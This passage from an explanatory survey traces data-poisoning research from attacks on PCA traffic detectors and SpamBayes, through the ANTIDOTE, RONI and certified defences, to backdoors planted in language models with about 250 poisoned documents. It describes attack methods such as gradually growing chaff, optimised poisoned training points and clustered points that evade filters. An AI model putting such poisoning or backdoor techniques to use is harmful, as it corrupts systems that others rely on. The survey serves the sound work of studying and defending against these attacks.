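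The alarm threshold also had to change. Lakhina and colleagues had believed that normal traffic was reasonably close to Gaussian but had not checked closely. The Berkeley group found that the residuals were not Gaussian and that large ones were too common. With PCA-GRID, the Q-statistic was far too low and would have flagged much of the normal traffic. ANTIDOTE instead uses a Laplace distribution, which allows for more extreme values. If the operator accepts false alarms on a share β of normal measurements, the threshold is

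*m* + *b* ln(1/(2β))

where *m* is the median of the squared residuals in the training data and *b* is a measure of their spread based on the MAD. A few extreme residuals therefore have little effect on the threshold.

### How well ANTIDOTE worked

The group ran the same attacks on both detectors.

| Test | PCA detector | ANTIDOTE |
|---|---|---|
| No poisoning | Misses 3.67% of floods | Nearly as good overall |
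| One week of Add-More-If-Bigger, 10% chaff | Misses 28% | Misses about half as many |
| Boiling Frog, 2% weekly growth, after ten weeks | Misses more than 50% | Misses less than 20% |

ANTIDOTE was slightly worse than PCA on clean data but already better with 5 percent chaff. At 10 percent, it did better on most of the 144 flows. PCA was slightly better on some, but both detectors worked very well on those.

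When the Boiling Frog attack increased its chaff by 5 or 15 percent a week, its success against ANTIDOTE peaked after a few weeks and then fell. As the chaff increased, ANTIDOTE flagged more of it and kept it out of the next training set. But when the chaff grew by only 1 or 2 percent a week, ANTIDOTE discarded only about 9 percent of it, and the attacker's success rose slowly.

The globally informed attacker, who did best against PCA, did worst against ANTIDOTE, because the group had designed his chaff to exploit variance. The uninformed attacker's random chaff worked better because it shifts about half of the time slots by the same amount, and the MAD stops being reliable when half are shifted. An attacker who knew about ANTIDOTE might exploit this. Nelson's thesis leaves open what the worst attack on ANTIDOTE would be, so the experiments show resistance only to attacks designed for PCA.

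### Limits of the experiments

The floods were artificial, and each one set the flow's traffic to the same large value, whatever the flow's usual size. Rubinstein and colleagues acknowledged this weakness but kept the method so that their results could be compared with earlier work. They estimated false alarms only from time slots in which traffic stayed close to a smoothed forecast. These were the calmest periods, so both detectors would probably raise more false alarms in practice.

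The Boiling Frog results come from simulated traffic. The group had six months of real Abilene data, but the traffic changed so much that the PCA detector often worked badly from one week to the next, even without an attack. They therefore generated traffic with regular daily and weekly cycles, random noise and occasional surges. They argued that steady traffic is the easiest case for PCA, so an attack that works there is a strong result. This is a fair argument for the attack but not for the defence, because chaff stands out more clearly against steady traffic. Nobody can tell from these tests whether ANTIDOTE would recognise chaff when normal traffic is also drifting.

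The group also poisoned only one flow at a time. They expected an attacker with several entry points to be more powerful and left that case to later research.

### A fragile detector without an attacker

Other researchers had already questioned whether PCA detectors were reliable at all. In *Sensitivity of PCA for Traffic Anomaly Detection* (2007), Ringberg, Soule and colleagues ran Lakhina's software on a week of traffic from Abilene and from Géant, a European research network. They used measurements of how widely traffic was spread across addresses and ports, and checked many of the alarms by hand.

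The results depended heavily on the number of components in the normal subspace. In one set of Géant data, the share of false alarms ranged from 3.1 to 15.8 percent with two to six components. In another, it rose from 9.2 percent with six components to 31.6 percent with eight. None of the standard rules for choosing the number worked reliably. Ringberg and colleagues concluded that the good early results owed much to how well Lakhina's team knew both the method and their data.

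Ringberg and colleagues also found a case of accidental poisoning. During an outage on Géant in November 2005, 75 of 77 input links carried no traffic, yet the detector flagged fewer than 13 percent of the links. The outage had added so much variance that PCA included it in the normal subspace. They suggested removing large anomalies before training, but warned that medium-sized ones might remain and distort the result. The Boiling Frog attack also relies on anomalies that escape removal.

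This makes the Berkeley attack more plausible but less surprising. If an outage can corrupt the detector by accident, an attacker should be able to do it on purpose. Rubinstein and colleagues replied that an outage is easy to see, while an attacker can keep the chaff subtle, and that the earlier study had offered no defence. They thought ANTIDOTE might also help with outages but did not test this.

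### Reception among network researchers

In *Applying PCA for Traffic Anomaly Detection*, Brauckhoff, Salamatian and May argued instead that the instability arises because PCA ignores the order of measurements in time, and they proposed a method that uses it. Rubinstein and colleagues wanted to see that method tested against poisoning.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2011), in *Structural Analysis of Network Traffic Matrix via Relaxed Principal Component Pursuit*, cited the Berkeley attack as evidence of PCA's weakness and described ANTIDOTE as more robust. They instead split traffic into a regular part, large anomalies and noise. They also found that PCA was unstable on Abilene's 2004 traffic. They tried to classify each component as a regular cycle, a spike or noise. Over eight weeks, the components that did not fit exactly one class accounted for between 0.3 and 98 percent of the variation.

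Madani and Valjic (2018), in *Robustness of Deep Autoencoders in Intrusion Detection under Adversarial Contamination*, tested an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress and reconstruct normal data. Data it reconstructs badly are treated as suspicious. They repeatedly retrained it on data it had classified itself, so any attack it missed could contaminate the next round of training. Its detection rate stayed steadier than that of a PCA-based classifier. They cited ANTIDOTE as a more robust form of PCA but compared the autoencoder with an ordinary PCA classifier, which leaves open whether it would also have outperformed ANTIDOTE.

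## What later poisoning research took from the two papers

Many later papers cite the SpamBayes attack or ANTIDOTE only as an example of a threat, and fewer build on a method or result from either paper.

### A limit on how far poisoning can go

In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov (2010) returned to the ball-shaped detector from the group's 2006 paper. The original detector never discarded old data. They gave it a fixed amount of memory, so that each new point replaces an old one and every attack point moves the centre by the same amount. With 1,000 training points, shifting the centre by three radii then takes about 3,000 attack points instead of 19,000.

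This assumes that the attacker supplies all the new data. Kloft and Laskov also considered an attacker who supplies only a share ν of it. Each of his points pushes the centre outwards by a fixed amount, while honest points pull it back, more strongly the further it has moved. On average, the centre cannot move more than

ν / (1 − ν)

radii. An attacker with 5 percent of the traffic can move it by about 0.05 radii, however long he continues. To move it by three radii, he needs 75 percent.

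The formula assumes that the detector keeps learning from all honest traffic. If the ball moves so far that it excludes some of this traffic, the attacker's share of the accepted data rises. Kloft and Laskov therefore proposed that the detector stop retraining when the false alarm rate passes a set limit. With a limit of 0.5 percent, the attacker with 5 percent of the traffic can move the centre by at most about 0.058 radii on average.

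They tested the theory on recorded web requests and 20 types of exploit. The exploits already looked almost normal, lying only 0.06 to 0.18 radii outside the ball, so an attacker needed only 5.5 to 15.2 percent of the traffic to get one accepted. For one exploit, the formula gave 15.2 percent. In a simulation, the attack succeeded with 16 percent and failed with 14, as the formula predicted.

Kloft and Laskov built directly on the 2006 example and used the group's classification to describe their attack. They cited the SpamBayes paper only in a list of known attacks.

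### Searching for harmful training data

A support vector machine (SVM) is a classifier that separates two classes with the widest possible margin. In 2012, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, showed how to construct a training point that damages one. The attacker takes a point from one class, labels it as the other, and trains an SVM with this point included. He then measures the SVM's loss on a separate set of correctly labeled points:

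*L* = Σ max(0, 1 − *y* *f*(*x*))

where *y* is the true label of a point *x*, either +1 or −1, and *f*(*x*) is the SVM's output for it. Next he calculates which way to move the poisoned point so that *L* rises fastest, moves it a small step in that direction, and retrains. He repeats this until *L* stops rising. The calculation works because small movements of one training point usually change the SVM smoothly. The search finds a good position for the poisoned point, though not necessarily the best one.

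Biggio and colleagues tried this on pairs of handwritten digits, such as 7 and 1, with 100 training images. In the examples they show, one poisoned image raised the error rate from 2–5 percent to 15–20 percent. An unoptimised mislabeled image did much less damage. One image has unusual influence in such a small training set, and the attacker also chooses its label. Biggio and colleagues acknowledged that an attacker may not be able to choose labels for a spam filter, because its users decide what counts as spam.

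They wrote that earlier researchers had studied poisoning "only for simple anomaly detection methods", and cited ANTIDOTE as an example. This leaves out the attack on SpamBayes, which is a classifier, even though one of them, Nelson, was the first author of that study. They did cite the SpamBayes paper, but only for the idea that an attacker who lacks the victim's training data can use similar data instead.

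The SpamBayes study had already treated poisoning as a maximisation problem. Its solution was simple because adding a word to the attack emails almost never hurts the attacker. Attacks on an SVM can't rely on a similar property, and the main advance in 2012 was a way to search for harmful data without it.

Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, gave the Berkeley group more credit. They objected to papers that date the study of attacks on machine learning from 2014, when researchers showed that tiny changes to an image could fool a neural network. They trace the field to evasion of spam filters in 2004 and place the earliest poisoning attacks between 2006 and 2010. They name the attacks on worm-signature generators, SpamBayes and the traffic detector, and say this work prepared the way for the optimisation approach.

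Biggio and Roli also reused the Berkeley classification. They kept its distinctions between integrity and availability attacks and between targeted and indiscriminate ones, and added attacks on privacy and a description of what the attacker knows. They classed backdoors as integrity attacks. Backdoors are a newer kind of poisoning that makes a neural network misbehave only when its input contains a chosen trigger.

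### RONI and targeted attacks

RONI, which rejects training messages that make the filter worse, had already failed against focused attacks in 2008. Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *Technical Report*, exploited this weakness in an attack called StingRay. To get a malware detector to accept a malicious Android app, an attacker takes harmless apps and adds a few of the malicious app's features, such as a permission it requests. The altered apps are still harmless, so the detector's operators label them harmless. When the detector trains on them, it learns to associate those features with harmless software.

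Before using an altered app, the attacker measures how much it harms his own classifier and discards it if the harm is too great. This test is much like RONI.

Suciu and colleagues also built a variant, tRONI, which measures how each training example affects the classification of one particular target. They tried both defences on four systems.

| System | StingRay's success rate | Attacks RONI undid | Attacks tRONI undid |
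|---|---|---|---|
| Android malware detector | 50% | 0% | 15% |
| Predictor of software exploits | 6% | 0% | 40% |
| Predictor of data breaches | 34% | Timed out | 20% |
| Image classifier | 70% | Too slow to run | Too slow to run |

Suciu and colleagues used a slightly modified version of RONI in these tests because they assumed that the defender had no clean data to test on. It often timed out on the malware detector, so the result there covers only the 97 successful attacks for which it finished. RONI did not undo any of the attacks. tRONI did better, but it has a serious limitation because the defender must already know which input the system got wrong. On the exploit predictor, tRONI also reduced the classifier's performance by about a third.

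The amount of computation RONI needs is a separate problem. SpamBayes learns by counting tokens, so retraining it for every message takes little computation. For the image classifier, either version of RONI would have required training more than 50,000 neural networks for each threshold tested.

StingRay was least effective when the attacker could change only part of the data. Against the breach predictor, it succeeded 63 percent of the time when the attacker could alter many features and 5 percent when few could be altered. Suciu and colleagues suggested that defenders use information from several unrelated sources, so that no attacker can influence all of it.

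### Poisoned data that looks normal

Other defences remove training data that looks unusual. Biggio and Roli reasoned that a poisoned example must differ from the rest of the data to have any effect, so a defender can look for outliers. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) showed in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* that this reasoning can fail. They attacked linear classifiers protected by outlier filters, adding poisoned data equal to 3 percent of the clean data. The error rate rose from 3 to 24 percent on a set of Enron emails and from 12 to 29 percent on film reviews.

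Their attacks use two tricks. Some filters discard any point far from its neighbours, so the attacker puts the poisoned points close together so that they become each other's neighbours. Other filters measure something that a few added points barely change, such as the distance to the average of a class, so the attacker can predict which points these filters will accept and search among those for the most harmful ones.

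Koh and colleagues assumed a strong attacker who knows the clean training data, the training method and even the test data. But they found that none of the older attacks they tried got past the filters. An attack that works on an unprotected classifier may therefore be easy to stop, but the same defence may fail against an attacker who has studied it.

Koh and colleagues credit the idea behind one of the filters, which they call the SVD defence, to the ANTIDOTE paper. The filter finds the main directions in the data and discards points with a large residual. This is essentially the calculation in Lakhina's traffic detector, which the Berkeley group had attacked. The SVD defence lacks both ANTIDOTE's robust choice of directions and its threshold, so its failure is weak evidence against ANTIDOTE.

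Koh and colleagues did not test RONI, which judges a training example by its effect rather than its appearance. But their warning about testing applies to ANTIDOTE, because the Berkeley group had tried ANTIDOTE only against chaff designed for ordinary PCA.

### Guarantees for individual predictions

ANTIDOTE used robust statistics to limit how far a minority of bad data can shift an estimate. An operator cannot tell from this limit whether the detector will catch a particular flood. For each prediction, certified defences guarantee that the classifier would give the input the same label even if an attacker had tampered with up to a stated number of training samples.

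One method, deep partition aggregation, splits the training data into separate parts, trains a classifier on each, and has them vote. An added sample goes into only one part, so it can change only one vote. Suppose 100 classifiers vote 70 to 30 that an image shows a cat. Nineteen poisoned samples could at worst change the vote to 51 to 49, which would leave the label unchanged. *Run-Off Election* (2023) improves on this method and measures success by the share of test inputs that the system provably classifies correctly.

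In *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Jia, Cao and Gong (2020) proved a similar result for bagging, in which each classifier trains on a random sample of the data, so a poisoned example reaches only some of the classifiers.

These guarantees cover only small amounts of poison. With 100 classifiers, even a unanimous vote is safe against no more than 49 added samples, or about 0.1 percent of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a standard dataset. A guarantee against 1 percent, the share in the SpamBayes attack, would require more than 1,000 classifiers, and few of them would be accurate because each would be trained on only about 50 images.

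Another approach borrows from differential privacy, a way of training on personal data so that adding or removing one person's record hardly changes the result. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) explains that limiting the influence of any single sample on a model protects the privacy of the person who supplied it and also makes the model harder to poison.

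In *Enhancing the Antidote* (2023), Liu, Cullen, Rubinstein and two colleagues used this connection to build a certified defence. Their method trains on random samples of the data and adds noise, which puts a provable limit on the influence of a few poisoned examples. They reported guarantees more than twice as large as earlier ones. Despite its title, the paper does not develop ANTIDOTE, the 2009 detector.

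Researchers have since extended certification to backdoors. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) combines several of these techniques to cover changes to both the training data and the input. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) cites Liu and colleagues.

### Rubinstein's later work

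Rubinstein moved to the University of Melbourne and kept working on attacks against learning systems. In 2016, the Future of Life Institute, which funds research on AI safety, published a profile of his project to build software that tests such systems for weaknesses. The recommended grant was $98,532. According to the project's abstract, the software would treat evasion and poisoning as optimisation problems and solve them automatically. Biggio and colleagues had taken a similar approach with SVMs.

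In *AI Researcher Benjamin Rubinstein* (Kumar, 2016), Rubinstein compared the work to inspecting a castle, with software that would look for holes in the walls. "We're not giving you a new castle," he said. He thought attackers have a natural advantage because they need only one way in, while "the defender needs to succeed at all points". He also worried that existing methods required the people who run security systems to know too much mathematics, and he wanted a tool they could use without it.

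In 2019, Rubinstein published a textbook on adversarial machine learning with Joseph, Nelson and Tygar. His later research includes backdoors in language models and poisoning attacks on machine translation and on methods for removing data from a trained model.

Rubinstein and his co-authors also argue in *Position* (2025) that certified robustness is promising but far from ready for wide use in securing AI. They draw largely on research into evasion, but a certificate against poisoning has a similar weakness. It covers a stated number of altered samples, and the defender rarely knows how many an attacker has altered. He also co-wrote a 2024 paper on how an attacker can use certificates to construct better adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a classifier.

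### Poisoning language models

Biggio and Roli's examples of poisoning outside the laboratory include Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter. Microsoft shut it down after 16 hours because it had begun posting racist and offensive comments. Large language models are much more exposed to poisoning because they train on text from across the web, where almost anyone can publish.

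In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that the number of poisoned documents needed to plant a backdoor in a language model hardly depends on the model's size. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, giving the larger ones more text. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to make any of them produce gibberish when a prompt contained a trigger phrase. For the largest model, this was about 0.00016 percent of the training text.

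The SpamBayes attack needed 1 percent of the training messages, or about 100 emails in an inbox of 10,000. In an inbox ten times as large, an attacker would need about 1,000 emails for the same effect, because they have to outweigh all the legitimate mail that contains ordinary words.

By contrast, a word that never occurs in legitimate mail gets a raw score of 1 as soon as it appears in spam, and ten spam messages bring its final score to 0.95 regardless of the size of the inbox. A trigger phrase that hardly ever occurs in normal text is more like this kind of word, because there are few clean examples of it to outweigh the poisoned ones. A language model does not keep a separate score for each phrase, so the comparison cannot fully explain the 2025 result, but it makes the near-constant number of poisoned samples less surprising.

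The damage is also different. The dictionary attack made SpamBayes block a large share of ordinary mail, while the language models misbehaved only when the trigger was present. The 2025 result means that a defender cannot rely on the volume of clean text to dilute a backdoor, but it does not mean that 250 documents can ruin a language model for everyone. RONI would not help at this scale because it would have to retrain models for every document it checked.
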